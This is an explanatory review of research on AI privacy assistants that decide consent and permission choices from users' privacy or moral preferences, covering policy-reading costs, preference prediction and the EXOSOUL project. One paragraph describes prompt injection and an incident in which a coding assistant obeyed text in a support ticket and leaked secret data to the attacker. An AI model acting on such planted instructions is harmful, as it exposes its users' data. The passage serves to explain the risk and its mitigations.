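# AI Assistants That Make Privacy Choices According to a User's Ethical Preferences

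## The burden of privacy choices and what an assistant can take over

A privacy assistant is software that recommends or makes privacy choices for a user, based on their preferences. These are everyday choices, such as whether to accept a website's cookies (small files that a site stores on a device, often to track the person using it), let a phone app see the contact list, or leave a smart speaker on when friends visit. *SoK* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025), a review of 39 research papers on AI privacy assistants, separates choices that privacy law regulates from choices it does not directly mention. The first group includes asking a firm to delete data and giving or withdrawing consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The second includes phone permissions and posts on social networks. Most of the assistants in the review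 base their choices on what users want done with their data. A newer proposal is to base them on users' moral views as well.

Under privacy law, a requester (the website, app, firm or other agent that asks for data or consent) typically describes what it will do with the data, and the user agrees or refuses. This assumes that users read the description.

### How much there is to read

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long American internet users would need to read the privacy policy of every site they visited. Policies on the 75 most popular websites were typically about 2,500 words long, which would take ten minutes to read at an assumed 250 words a minute. From web-traffic data, they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would then take 244 hours a year, with a plausible range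 of 181 to 304, or about 40 minutes a day. At the time, people spent roughly 72 minutes a day online. McDonald and Cranor valued the reading time at $781 billion a year nationwide, while the entire US online advertising market was worth about $21 billion. The number of sites is the least certain input, because they had only weekly and monthly counts and had to scale them up to a year.

Privacy policies have grown longer since. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, collected more than 50,000 policy texts from 1996 to 2021 and found that the average length had nearly doubled in ten years, to 4,191 words in March 2021. A policy of that length takes 17 minutes to read, and reading the policy of every site a person visits would take more than 400 hours a year. Length rose significantly when the GDPR and California's privacy act took effect, although both laws were meant to give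 people more control. Only 6.7% of the 2021 policies met the readability standard that Florida sets for insurance contracts.

The 400-hour estimate does not measure present-day browsing, because Wagner kept the 2008 figure of 1,462 sites. It also depends on which sites are sampled. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), which includes less popular sites, gives a median policy length of 1,522 words for 2019, which yields about 150 hours by the same arithmetic. However, one visit often exposes a user to advertising and analytics firms with their own policies. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) estimates that reading every policy that applies to a single site takes 84.7 minutes on average. The estimates differ severalfold, but even the lowest is far more time than people will spend.

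Instead, people skip the text. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every thousand retail software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The terms took little effort to find, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lay in reading and understanding them. Software licences are not quite the same as privacy policies, but the obstacle is similar.

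Better presentation of privacy policies has limited benefits. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to decide whether their child could use a learning app. The parents saw the same privacy policy in one of six designs, some with highlighting, plain-language notes or enforced pauses, and then took a six-question quiz. In the best-performing design, which added a timed slide summary, 41.7% passed at the first attempt, which was not a statistically significant improvement on plain text. In the designs that let parents consent regardless of their score, 97.3% of those who failed the quiz consented. The child's request was imaginary, so the stakes were lower than in real life. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, argue that even if courts forced firms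 to cut their terms to a few paragraphs, people who already ask chatbots to read books for them would give those terms to a chatbot too.

People spend little time on consent by comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that EU residents spend 334 million hours a year on cookie banners, or about one hour per user. The calculation assumes 100 website visits a month, a banner on 85% of the sites and 3.5 seconds per banner. All three numbers are rough. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) detected banners in 76.1% of its snapshots of EU sites, and Euronews (2026) called the productivity savings the Commission derives from its estimate slightly inflated.

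Clicking through privacy choices takes users an hour or so each year, and fairly crude software could do it for them. Making those choices in an informed way would take hundreds of hours, and almost nobody does it. An assistant that took over this second task would be doing reading and judging that users have never done for themselves, which is the source of most of the difficulties with delegation.

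### Fatigue, resignation and manipulative design

Consent fatigue occurs when repeated requests wear down people's attention until they click whatever makes the request go away. Resignation is wanting more privacy but believing that refusing will change nothing. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (Xu and Li, 2026) connects both to wider research on privacy cynicism and learned helplessness, and notes that people make less effort to protect information they think is already exposed. *The Privacy Placebo* (Guo and Wei, 2026) describes a related habit, in which users scroll attentively through a notice as if reading it, but have already more or less decided to accept.

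Choice fatigue, in the strict sense, has less evidence behind it than its prominence in policy debates suggests. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomly varied the cookie banners people saw. An earlier version of the study found no evidence that frequent pop-ups increased choice fatigue. Repeated choices still take time, however, and in the paper's economic model, a single choice made in the browser benefits users much more than the best possible banner does, because they no longer spend time deciding again at every site.

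Firms also design consent requests to win agreement, using manipulative interfaces, or "dark patterns", that trick or press users into accepting what they might otherwise refuse. Pasquale and Carter give as examples bundling many terms into one consent, hiding the way to opt out, and setting permissive defaults. In the field experiment, placing options behind an extra click shifted choices strongly, while changes to visual elements alone had smaller effects. Guo and Wei propose measuring such obstacles with a script that follows the shortest visible path to the first real alternative to "accept all" and records the scrolling, waiting, keyboard dead ends and hidden controls along the way. Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025) attributes the practice to revenue, since firms profit when more visitors accept. It cites research finding that fewer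 than 15% of the 10,000 most popular European websites have banners that fully comply with the GDPR. This is a problem for anyone building an assistant, because a user's past clicks partly reflect what the banners were designed to produce.

### Privacy preferences and ethical preferences

A privacy preference is what a user wants done with personal data in a given situation, such as who may have it and for what purpose. An ethical preference is what a user thinks is right or acceptable in a situation that raises moral questions, including questions about effects on other people. The two are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same privacy setting.

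Suppose that Marta and Jonas both refuse to let a messaging app read their contact lists. Marta expects that sharing her list would bring her many promotional messages. Jonas thinks the phone numbers belong to his friends, who never agreed to share them. Because both phones are set to "deny", software that relied only on settings would treat Marta and Jonas as the same kind of user, even though their reasons would lead them to answer some other requests differently.

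| What the app asks for | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole contact list, with no limits on its use | refuses | refuses |
| The whole list, with a binding promise to send no promotional messages | allows | refuses |
| Only contacts who have agreed to be found, with promotional messages to the user | refuses | allows |

Jonas's reason would apply to group photos and to doorbell cameras that film the neighbours, as well as to contact lists. A spam filter would not help him with the photos or the cameras.

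The example also shows why a rule such as "never share contacts" or "always share location" fits most people badly. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting, an idea she calls contextual integrity. Judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about a heart condition expects the doctor to inform a cardiologist, but it would violate the patient's privacy if the same fact reached their employer. Marta's answer depends on what the recipient does with the list, and Jonas's depends on whom the data is about and whether those people agreed.

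Most privacy controls leave little room for preferences that vary with the situation. Xu and Li identify this problem with yes-or-no settings. A user may turn off location access for every social media app and then reveal their location in a post about their neighbourhood. Preferences also change over time, and someone who posted freely as a teenager may later have thousands of old posts to deal with on several platforms.

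### Degrees of delegation

How much an assistant takes over can vary widely. *Automated Informed Consent* (Andreotta and Lundgren, 2024) is mainly about the ethics of automating consent, and it distinguishes three versions of the practice.

The simplest approach is to refuse everything. The software needs no profile (a stored model of the user's preferences) and never gives delegated consent (agreement to a use of data that an assistant gives on the user's behalf). Its typical error is the wrong refusal, where it turns down something the user would have allowed. This may happen often, since Farronato and colleagues found that users accepted all cookies more than half of the time on banners without manipulative design. Some of those acceptances were probably hasty, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

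A semi-automated assistant decides some cases and asks the user about the rest. For example, it might refuse advertising cookies on its own but ask before a health app shares data with a hospital. If it asks often, the user is back to answering prompts, but if it asks rarely, it has to decide doubtful cases with little evidence.

A fully automated assistant decides every request, including those unlike any the user has seen before. Pasquale and Carter imagine a short interview in which users describe their views on privacy, much as patients use a brief form to record their wishes about end-of-life care. The assistant would extrapolate from the interview to each new request. Full automation saves the user the most effort, but the assistant may grant requests the user would have refused. Such a mistake is usually harder to repair than a wrong refusal, because the user can share data later but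 often cannot take it back.

An assistant can also advise without deciding. It reads the terms, flags what conflicts with the user's preferences and recommends an answer, and the user makes the choice. This spares the user most of the reading, but they are interrupted just as often. It also relies on people acting on what they learn, and the experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they will. The parents who failed the quiz and were free to consent had first been shown their wrong answers and the correct ones, and nearly all of them still consented.

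Some people are interested in handing over more. Xu and Li showed 116 people in the United States storyboards of nine possible AI privacy tools. The three highest-ranked tools all dealt with data already shared and gave the software half or full autonomy. However, liking a storyboard takes less trust than giving a working product access to one's accounts. According to Bruegel, the European Commission's 2025 proposal to reform the consent rules also mentions AI agents that would manage consent decisions for users.

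Those who want to relieve users of these choices disagree about how to do it. Some would build assistants that decide from privacy preferences. Others, among them the EXOSOUL research project, would give the assistant a moral profile of its user, which in principle could let it distinguish Jonas from Marta. A third group would rely on opt-out signals (machine-readable messages in which a browser or device states a user's fixed choice), terms set by users, or collective decisions instead of delegated judgement. They disagree on four questions: whether an assistant can accurately predict what the user would choose, whether the consent it gives is valid, whether delegation respects the user's autonomy, and whose interests the assistant serves when its provider (the organisation that builds or runs it) may profit from the data.

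## Assistants that learn privacy preferences and decide for the user

Supporters of privacy assistants point out that an Android user would have to make more than a hundred decisions to set the permissions for their apps (Smullen, Feng and colleagues, 2020, *The Best of Both Worlds*). Most people leave many of these settings alone, yet are often surprised and uncomfortable when they see what they have allowed. Asking them more often would only add to consent fatigue. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, give the example of a weather app that asks for access to the user's contacts before it shows the forecast. Someone in a hurry to know if it will rain agrees, against their real wishes.

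Unlike a tired or hurried person, software can read every request in full and apply the same standard each time. It can also keep track of distinctions that people forget. One participant in the study by Xu and Li wanted friends' wishes respected in group photos without having to remember them at every upload. Norman Sadeh, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a university press release by Spice (2016), *It's Automatic*, that people "just can't cope" with the complexity of their app settings. On this view, an assistant should be compared with a distracted person tapping "accept" rather than with a careful reader who has unlimited time. Even an assistant that makes some mistakes could follow that person's wishes more closely than their own taps do.

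Assistants could also make finer control practical. Phone owners can typically choose whether an app may use their location, but can't allow it for maps and refuse it for advertising. Choosing by purpose would require many more decisions. Smullen and colleagues count 324 for 36 apps, three kinds of data and three purposes. Hardly anyone would make them all, so settings this detailed are only useful if software can fill in most of them.

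### Learning preferences and describing requests

An assistant first has to learn what the user wants, either by asking or by watching what the user chooses. Asking works from the first day, when there are no past choices to learn from. Some designs ask as many as 50 questions, while the phone assistant from Sadeh's group at Carnegie Mellon asks at most five. The short interview that Pasquale and Carter imagine for their consumer agents would serve the same purpose. The weakness of asking is that people do not always act on the preferences they state.

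Watching what users do avoids that problem but creates another, because past behaviour includes default settings and careless taps. Morel and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which an assistant learns from old decisions and then keeps repeating them. *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), an early draft of the Carnegie Mellon group's study, explains how the group tried to improve its data before learning from it. They sent participants a daily "nudge", a message showing how often apps had used their location, contacts or other data, and often why, so that people would reconsider their settings. They also ignored settings for apps that a participant never opened during the study, unless the participant had chosen those settings deliberately.

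The assistant then needs a description of each request that it can compare with others. A full description would cover the data, the requester, the purpose and how long the requester keeps the data. A weather app that uses a phone's location for a forecast and deletes it the same day makes a very different request from one that sells the location to advertisers and keeps it for two years. Liu and colleagues described each request by the category of app, the type of data and the likely purpose, and scored each user's past answers from −1 (always refused) to 1 (always allowed). They grouped apps into categories because they had too little data on individual apps. Neither their description nor the one Smullen and colleagues used later includes how long the requester keeps the data.

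In the first Carnegie Mellon field study, participants' decisions depended heavily on why an app wanted a permission. They refused 25% of permissions used for targeted advertising, compared with about 13% of those that apps needed to function. They refused half of the requests for contacts for advertising and none of those for social networking. An assistant that recorded only that an app had requested contacts, and not why, would average these answers, and the average would suit neither kind of request.

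### Predicting a choice the user has not made

When a new request arrives, few users will have answered one exactly like it, so the assistant has to generalise. One method is to sort people into profiles. The Carnegie Mellon software grouped its first participants into seven clusters with similar settings, then asked each new user a few questions to place them in one. It predicted the new user's choices largely from those of the people in that cluster.

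Collaborative filtering, a technique familiar from online recommendations, does without fixed groups. It finds "neighbours", meaning other users who have made similar choices in the past, and gives more weight to those who resemble the user most. A simple version is a similarity-weighted average:

predicted choice = (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here d is a neighbour's decision on the request (1 for allow, 0 for refuse), and s is that neighbour's similarity to the user, from 0 to 1. The software calculates similarity from requests that both people have answered. If they agreed on nine out of ten, for example, s could be 0.9.

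Suppose a running app asks for Lena's location history, and three other users have already answered the same request.

| Neighbour | Similarity to Lena | Decision | Similarity × decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | allow (1) | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.6 | refuse (0) | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | allow (1) | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.8 | | 1.2 |

The prediction is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. This favours allowing the request, but an assistant that needs at least 0.8 to grant it would ask Lena. The result is sensitive to the similarity scores. If the second neighbour's similarity were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the prediction would be 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8, which meets the threshold, so the assistant would share her location history without asking.

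The 0.67 is the share of neighbours who allowed the request, weighted by their similarity to Lena, and may not be the probability that she would allow it. The formula divides by the total similarity, so similarities of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 would give the same result, even though those neighbours have almost nothing in common with her. Serramia and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure of confidence, based on how similar the neighbours are and how many known preferences they share with the user. The assistant would act only when the prediction was clear and the confidence high.

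Collaborative filtering can predict a user's choices without information about what a contact list is or why anyone would protect one. Serramia and colleagues see this as a major advantage because a user's moral values and the details of each situation are hard to obtain. They suggest that people who make similar choices may also have similar moral views, in which case the method would indirectly take those views into account. Serramia and Criado tested the approach on smart assistant users' privacy preferences in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (2023). They propose either adopting the predictions directly or showing them to users who are working out what they want.

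Software that learns moral views indirectly can fail to distinguish between people who make the same choices for different reasons. Marta and Jonas have both refused to share their contacts, Marta to avoid promotional messages and Jonas to protect his friends. If their records match, the software will treat them as perfect neighbours and use each one's choices to predict the other's. It will be wrong about one of them when an app promises to send no promotional messages. More data would eventually separate them, but only after they had answered requests where their reasons led to different choices.

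### Deciding, changing the setting and learning from mistakes

The threshold for acting depends on how many questions and errors users will tolerate. Smullen and colleagues measured this trade-off in a survey of 994 Android users in the United States. Each participant said whether they would let six apps access their contacts, calendar and location, first with no purpose given and then for three different purposes. The researchers sorted the participants into profiles. Their software made a recommendation only when enough people in a profile agreed, and otherwise asked the user.

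The researchers judged a threshold of 80% agreement to be the best compromise between accuracy and the number of questions. Lowering it to 70% reduced the number of questions by about three per user but also reduced accuracy by about five percentage points, while raising it to 90% had roughly the opposite effect. In a simulation of a phone with 36 apps, a version with 14 profiles needed only about 45 questions to settle all 324 decisions, with 85% accuracy.

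That is a large saving, but 15% of 324 is about 49 wrong settings. The assistant's own decisions were also less accurate than the 85% figure suggests, because the formula counts every question the assistant asks the user as a correct result. Participants stated their preferences in a survey and might have chosen differently on their own phones.

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly allowing a request and wrongly refusing one. Since wrongly allowing a request is usually harder to undo, a cautious designer could require much stronger evidence for allowing a request than for refusing it. Serramia and colleagues also propose that the assistant ask the user directly in sensitive situations, even when its prediction is clear. They suggest identifying these situations from other users' choices, for example by looking for requests that many people forbid.

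Better predictions may also require more personal information. Marital status was a strong predictor in the survey, with divorced, widowed and never-married people more likely to refuse. Smullen and colleagues acknowledge that users may not want to disclose such details to get help with their privacy settings. They expect that many users would agree if given strong guarantees about how the assistant would use the information, but did not test this.

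After deciding, the assistant has to change a setting. This is easiest where the operating system enforces the choice, as it does for app permissions on phones. On social networks, users often cannot check whether the platform respects their choice. The available setting may also be less specific than the user's preference. One Carnegie Mellon participant disliked Snapchat's use of contacts for tracking but still allowed access to keep a feature that depended on it. Even an assistant that predicted this preference perfectly could not have acted on it, because no setting allowed the feature while blocking the tracking.

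The last step is to learn from corrections. If a user reverses a decision, the assistant can record the new choice and use it in later predictions. The profiles in Smullen and colleagues' study, however, stay fixed once the software has built them. Serramia and colleagues suggest predicting old preferences again from time to time, in case people's views have changed.

Corrections are uneven evidence because users notice some errors more easily than others. Wrongly refusing a permission often breaks part of an app. One participant in the first field study switched off a permission and realised at once that the app would no longer send him messages. Wrongly granting one usually has no visible effect, so the user has no reason to correct it. An assistant that learned only from corrections would therefore tend to become more permissive over time, even if its users did not want it to.

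### The Carnegie Mellon phone assistant

*Follow My Recommendations*, by Liu, Andersen and colleagues, describes the 2016 field test of the Carnegie Mellon assistant, the most cited study in Morel and colleagues' review. Earlier research had suggested that answers to a few questions could predict many of a person's privacy settings, but nobody had built an assistant that worked this way and tested it with real users.

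The group first built its profiles from the settings of 84 Android users. One generally permissive profile covered 67 of them, and another covered two users who refused almost everything. The other 15 were spread over five profiles in which choices varied with the type of app and the purpose. In the draft study, using the profiles raised the software's prediction score from 74% to 90%, where 100% is perfect.

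The group then recruited 72 people for the field test, all using their own phones. Of these, 49 used the assistant and 23 did not. According to the draft, the app spent two days recording how often other apps used personal data. On the third day it asked each person in the assistant group up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they were willing to share a type of data for a given purpose, and then listed the permissions it recommended refusing. Users could accept, change or reject the list. For the next six days, everyone received a daily nudge to review their settings.

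Users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations and later changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted, even though repeated nudges gave them reasons to reconsider. This is better evidence than a survey can provide because the choices affected apps that people used. Users who rejected recommendations mostly did so because an app would have lost features or stopped working.

The results are less informative about an assistant that acts alone, because users approved the changes themselves. If the software had applied all its recommendations automatically, about one in five would have gone against the user's decision. Spice presents automatic decisions as a possibility once assistants have proved trustworthy enough.

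The assistant also recommended only refusals, so the adoption rate does not measure how often it missed a permission that the user would have wanted to refuse. The draft gives some indication of this from an earlier stage of the field test, when 29 people had used the assistant. On the day they received their recommendations, they refused 208 permissions, and the assistant had missed 85 of these, or about 40%. Liu and colleagues concluded that it had room to recommend more refusals.

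The participants were also not typical phone users, because the test required "rooted" phones, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions, which attracted young, technically skilled people. In the group that supplied the profiles, 78 of the 84 were men and the median age was 23. The evidence on how users felt is mixed. Spice reports that people with the assistant ended up more comfortable with their settings than people without it, whereas the draft, with 51 participants in all, reports no statistically significant difference.

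### User control, legal requirements and testing

Few later projects have tested their assistants as thoroughly. Of the 39 papers that Morel and colleagues reviewed, only 16 evaluated the assistant with users. The reviewers rated 12 of those studies low or very low in quality and only two high, including the Carnegie Mellon field test. Many of the other papers checked predictions against an existing dataset, which does not measure whether people would find the assistant usable or accept its decisions.

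The papers also define accuracy differently. Some measure how often the software correctly predicts a user's choice, while others measure how often it detects a data leak or how acceptable users find its suggestions. A system with 90% accuracy in one paper may therefore be no better than one with 75% in another.

Most of the working systems give users some control by asking them to confirm a decision before it takes effect. Only two of the systems clearly let users withdraw permission later through the assistant itself. Users may also struggle to judge what they are confirming, since several assistants tell them only the type of data involved. Just one paper explicitly addresses how to explain the software's decisions.

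Legal requirements receive even less attention. Only four papers mention them, and none presents an assistant designed to handle consent as the GDPR defines it. One of the four concedes that an automated reply to a permission request might not count as legal consent, while another claims that its system complies with the GDPR. This lack of attention is partly because 17 of the papers appeared before the GDPR was enacted and only 12 have authors at institutions in the EU. Morel and colleagues recommend that assistants that help with consent meet the legal conditions for it. They would also like assistants to help people use their other rights, such as asking for a copy of their data or having it deleted.

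The reviewers were surprised to find no assistant for web browsers, although cookie banners are among the most familiar privacy annoyances. The systems they found handle phone apps, social media, connected devices such as smart speakers, and in one case cloud storage. None of them uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, because the review covers research published up to 2023. Language models can read a privacy policy or a request in ordinary language, which the older systems mostly could not. By 2025, researchers had begun to measure how well these models predict privacy choices.

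### Assistants that work across platforms

Newer proposals give the assistant much more to do. Xu and Li interviewed 12 people in the United States who worried about sharing information across several apps. Many of their problems spanned more than one app. One woman realised that someone who knew only her first name from a dating app might find her through Google and her profile on Strava, a fitness app that displayed her real name. She also discovered that an app had kept all her previous addresses, including some she had forgotten. Phone permission settings would not solve either problem.

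Xu and Li based the nine imaginary tools in their storyboards on the interviews. Each survey participant saw three of them at random. The favourite was a "digital identity manager", which would search for public information that could identify the user and suggest ways to make their accounts more anonymous. Of the 37 people who saw it, 21 ranked it first. The next most popular were a tool that would update old posts whenever the user's preferences changed and one that would regularly delete the user's past inputs.

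Xu and Li infer from this that people are willing to hand over control when the job is large and tedious. Two of the tools that only gave information or advice received middling scores for effectiveness, which supports this interpretation. But all three favourites also cleaned up data people had already shared, so participants may have liked the task more than the automation. A fully automatic tool for deciding who sees new posts came fourth, and a partly automatic one for removing sensitive details from text and pictures came eighth.

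The lowest-ranked tool would model the privacy preferences of different users so that they could protect one another. It is the closest of the nine to what Jonas wants. More than half of the people who saw it ranked it last of their three, although they generally thought it would work. They may have had more pressing problems of their own.

Many participants expected AI to be more accurate than they were themselves. One hoped it would "minimize human errors", and another thought it would prevent posts from going to the wrong audience. Xu and Li think some of this confidence is misplaced, because AI models still have trouble judging what is appropriate between particular people. The study's format may have encouraged the confidence, since each storyboard ended with the tool solving the problem and participants never saw a tool delete the wrong photo or misjudge a friendship.

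Others wanted an assistant that was independent of the platforms, human checks on its work and a say in what it removed. Some worried that anyone who broke into the assistant could reach all of their accounts.

An attacker might not need to break in, because AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in a message or web page, and the software follows them as if they came from its user. Xu and Li describe an incident in which a programming assistant with broad access to a company's database read a customer support ticket, treated text in it as a command, and copied secret information into a reply that the attacker could read. A privacy assistant that tidied someone's inbox would be exposed to the same attack, because strangers can send it text.

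Xu and Li recommend giving such assistants only the access they need for each task, keeping a record of what they do, and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. These precautions would reduce the damage from an attack or a mistake, but an assistant with narrow access could not manage a person's data everywhere at once, which is much of its appeal.

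## Assistants that act on a user's moral preferences

Supporters of moral profiles want an assistant to find out at the start why a user makes certain choices, so that it can tell Jonas from Marta before their settings differ. This matters most when a request affects other people, as with contact lists and group photos.

A moral profile could also guide choices that have little to do with personal data. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) give everyday examples in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*: whether an assistant should switch off its user's ad blocker on an independent newspaper's website, offer the user's early appointment to someone in a wheelchair, or suggest an ethically sourced product that costs more. People answer such questions differently, and the law mostly leaves the choice to them.

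### The EXOSOUL project

EXOSOUL, a project of the University of L'Aquila and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, is the longest-running attempt described here. In *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), project members Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues describe its goal as a "software exoskeleton", a protective layer between a person and the digital world that would block or adapt any interaction the person would find morally unacceptable. The project began more than ten years ago and includes philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers as well as computer scientists. It was still active in autumn 2025, when its published meeting schedule included talks on ethical profiling with language models and on the ethics of age verification.

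The project borrows a distinction between hard and soft ethics from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. It uses "hard ethics" to mean the laws and shared norms that every system must obey, and "soft ethics" to mean an individual's moral preferences within those limits. For example, a train company's booking site has to comply with the GDPR for every customer, but whether to add a payment to offset the journey's carbon emissions depends on the customer's soft ethics.

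Floridi defines soft ethics more narrowly, as what people ought to do over and above what the law requires. Donati and colleagues extend it to the freedom to choose among permitted actions according to one's own priorities. So on the project's definition, someone who does only the legal minimum also has a soft ethics, and the assistant should respect it.

### One consent request, step by step

In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues published a plan for the "proxy", the part of the exoskeleton that deals with websites and apps. The proxy would handle, for example, a photo site's request to scan a user's albums for faces and suggest names for the people in them.

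When Jonas first uses the proxy, he fills in a questionnaire, and the software gives him a default profile based on his answers. The proxy then analyses the site's request, which raises an ethical question because Jonas's albums are full of friends who have not agreed to a scan. It condenses the question into something like "May this site identify people who have not agreed to it?" and passes it to an inference engine, which works out an answer from the profile. If the answer is no, the proxy fills in the form to refuse the scan, and Jonas confirms or overrules this choice. Overruling it helps to turn the default profile into a customised one. Where the law forbids the scan, hard ethics applies instead of the profile.

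Since the user confirms every choice, the plan is closer to advice than to full delegation. The proxy's first task may be its hardest, because a form that asks for "access to media" might not mention friends, and noticing that they are affected takes some moral judgement. The 2022 study addressed the more limited problem of how to create the default profiles.

### Profiles based on personality tests

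The researchers recruited 330 students at the University of L'Aquila and removed 13 outliers, leaving 317 with an average age of about 20. In a questionnaire that took around 15 minutes, the students rated their agreement with statements from existing psychological tests. Two scales measured idealism, the belief that one should never harm others, and relativism, the belief that right and wrong depend on the situation. Four others measured the personality traits of honesty-humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and a short scale measured respect for law and order.

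The students also reported how often they did certain things online, which the researchers grouped into "privacy violation", copyright infringement and caution. Caution included reading a site's privacy policy before registering. The label "privacy violation" is misleading because it covers misusing other people's data, such as using a friend's photo without permission, and not what students allow firms to do with their own data.

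A clustering program sorted the students into two groups by their moral outlook and personality. Alfieri and colleagues named the 210 students in the larger group "virtuous" and the other 107 "opportunist". The virtuous students scored higher on idealism, honesty and conscientiousness, and lower on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. They also reported fewer privacy violations and copyright infringements, and more caution.

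These differences were statistically significant, but that does not make the groups useful for predicting what one person will do. A better guide is the share of the variation in behaviour that group membership explains. The published F values, which compare the differences between groups with the differences within them, are enough to calculate it:

share explained = (F × a) ÷ (F × a + b)

Here a is the number of groups minus one, and b is the number of people minus the number of groups. For privacy violation with two groups, F is 26.09, a is 1 and b is 315, so the share is 26.09 ÷ 341.09, or about 8%.

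| Reported behaviour | Explained by two groups | Explained by four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing other people's data | 8% | 7% |
| Copyright infringement | 9% | 8% |
| Caution | 2% | 4% |

Explaining 8% of the variation is respectable for a personality questionnaire but very little for an assistant, because over 90% of the variation is between people with the same profile. The groups explain almost none of the variation in caution, which is the closest of the three to the choices a privacy assistant makes.

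The four-group version comes from the theory behind the idealism and relativism scales, which divides people into four moral types. The students were divided into 86 "legalists", 79 "sensible" students, 77 "opportunists" and 75 "virtuous" students. The opportunists differed from the other three groups in how often they misused other people's data, but those three did not differ significantly from one another.

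A statistical test in the study assigned about 98% of the students to the correct one of the two groups. The test used the same scores that had created the groups, so the result shows that the groups were distinct but is not evidence about the students' behaviour. The "ethical" profiles were largely personality profiles, since group membership explains 49% of the variation in honesty and humility and 45% in narcissism, but only 12% in idealism and 6% in relativism.

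### Asking for reasons

The team soon abandoned this approach. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) write that this was mainly because the first questionnaire had poor predictive power. They concluded that calling someone idealistic or Machiavellian was neither necessary nor sufficient for working out how that person would act in a particular case. They also thought that labelling users this way was judgemental.

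Their new questionnaire describes 13 situations, and users say what they would do in each. In one, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down and a clerk starts writing out numbers by hand for a growing queue. The user says whether they would stop to help, then rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four considerations influenced the answer: consequences for others, consequences for themselves, personal experience, and respect for the law. Other situations include finding a wallet with €1,000 and no identification, and seeing ripe fruit in a private park with an open gate.

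In principle, these ratings could distinguish Jonas, who would rate the consequences for others highly, from Marta, who would rate the consequences for herself highly.

Of the 122 people who took part in the first trial, 88 completed the questionnaire, taking 26 minutes on average. Alfieri and colleagues checked whether each situation brought out the consideration they had designed it to test. The results are less clear than the researchers suggest. The 14 people who would not tell an acquaintance about a lie that was damaging the acquaintance's reputation rated the consequences for themselves at 4.36 on average. The researchers took this as a sign that the situation worked, but the same people rated personal experience higher, at 4.43. Among the 76 who would leave the fruit alone, respect for the law averaged 4.04 and personal experience was almost as high, at 4.01.

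Ratings of personal experience averaged more than 4 in every example the researchers report, regardless of what people decided. Because almost everyone rated it highly, it could not help tell people apart, and the researchers acknowledge that it was not very informative. They plan to replace it with two other considerations, the satisfaction a choice brings and the self-image it creates.

The trial did not test whether the new answers predict behaviour better than the personality profiles had, although that was the main reason for the change. It is also only loosely related to privacy, since none of the seven situations shown in the paper involves deciding whether to give personal data to a requester.

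### Preferences as dispositions

A user's thirteen answers are useful only if an assistant can apply them to situations the questionnaire did not include. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating each preference as a disposition, which is a tendency that appears under the right conditions. A sugar cube is soluble even while it is dry, but it dissolves only when it is put in a liquid such as hot tea. Similarly, a helpful person tends to help when someone needs it. A moral profile would then be a set of conditional rules about what the user tends to do in each kind of situation.

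Before storing such a rule, the software has to check that the user's answer and reasons fit together. If someone helps the post office clerk but gives the consequences for others the lowest rating, the software should discard the answer. In 2024 the team had no method for this check. They assumed a "moral oracle" that would give the right verdict, and left building one to future work. The check was difficult partly because the software would have to classify helping the clerk, but not stealing fruit, as a good deed.

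The 2024 version also generalised very broadly. It sorted situations by which of the four considerations they tested, and applied a preference found in one situation to all others in the same category. If someone would take the fruit and gave the law a low rating, the system labelled them "law defying" and would apply that label in any other situation that mainly tested respect for the law. But taking an apple from an empty park is weak evidence of how a person would treat a data protection rule.

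In their 2026 paper, Donati and colleagues replace the oracle with a calculation. The designer of the questionnaire rates each possible action in advance on the four considerations, which now include "social norms" instead of the law. The software compares these ratings with the user's by dividing the sum of the smaller numbers in each pair by the sum of the larger ones. In their example, the designer rates taking the fruit at 1 for consequences for others, 4 for consequences for oneself, 1 for social norms and 3 for personal experience. A user who takes it gives ratings of 1, 5, 1 and 5. The similarity is (1 + 4 + 1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 5 + 1 + 5), or 0.75. This is above the example's threshold of 0.7, so the software stores the disposition.

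The calculation depends on the designer's moral assumptions. Suppose another user would take the fruit for a hungry neighbour and gives ratings of 5, 1, 1 and 3. The similarity is then 6 ÷ 13, or 0.46, and the software discards the answer as inconsistent. The user's reasoning makes sense, but the designer had assumed that people take fruit for themselves.

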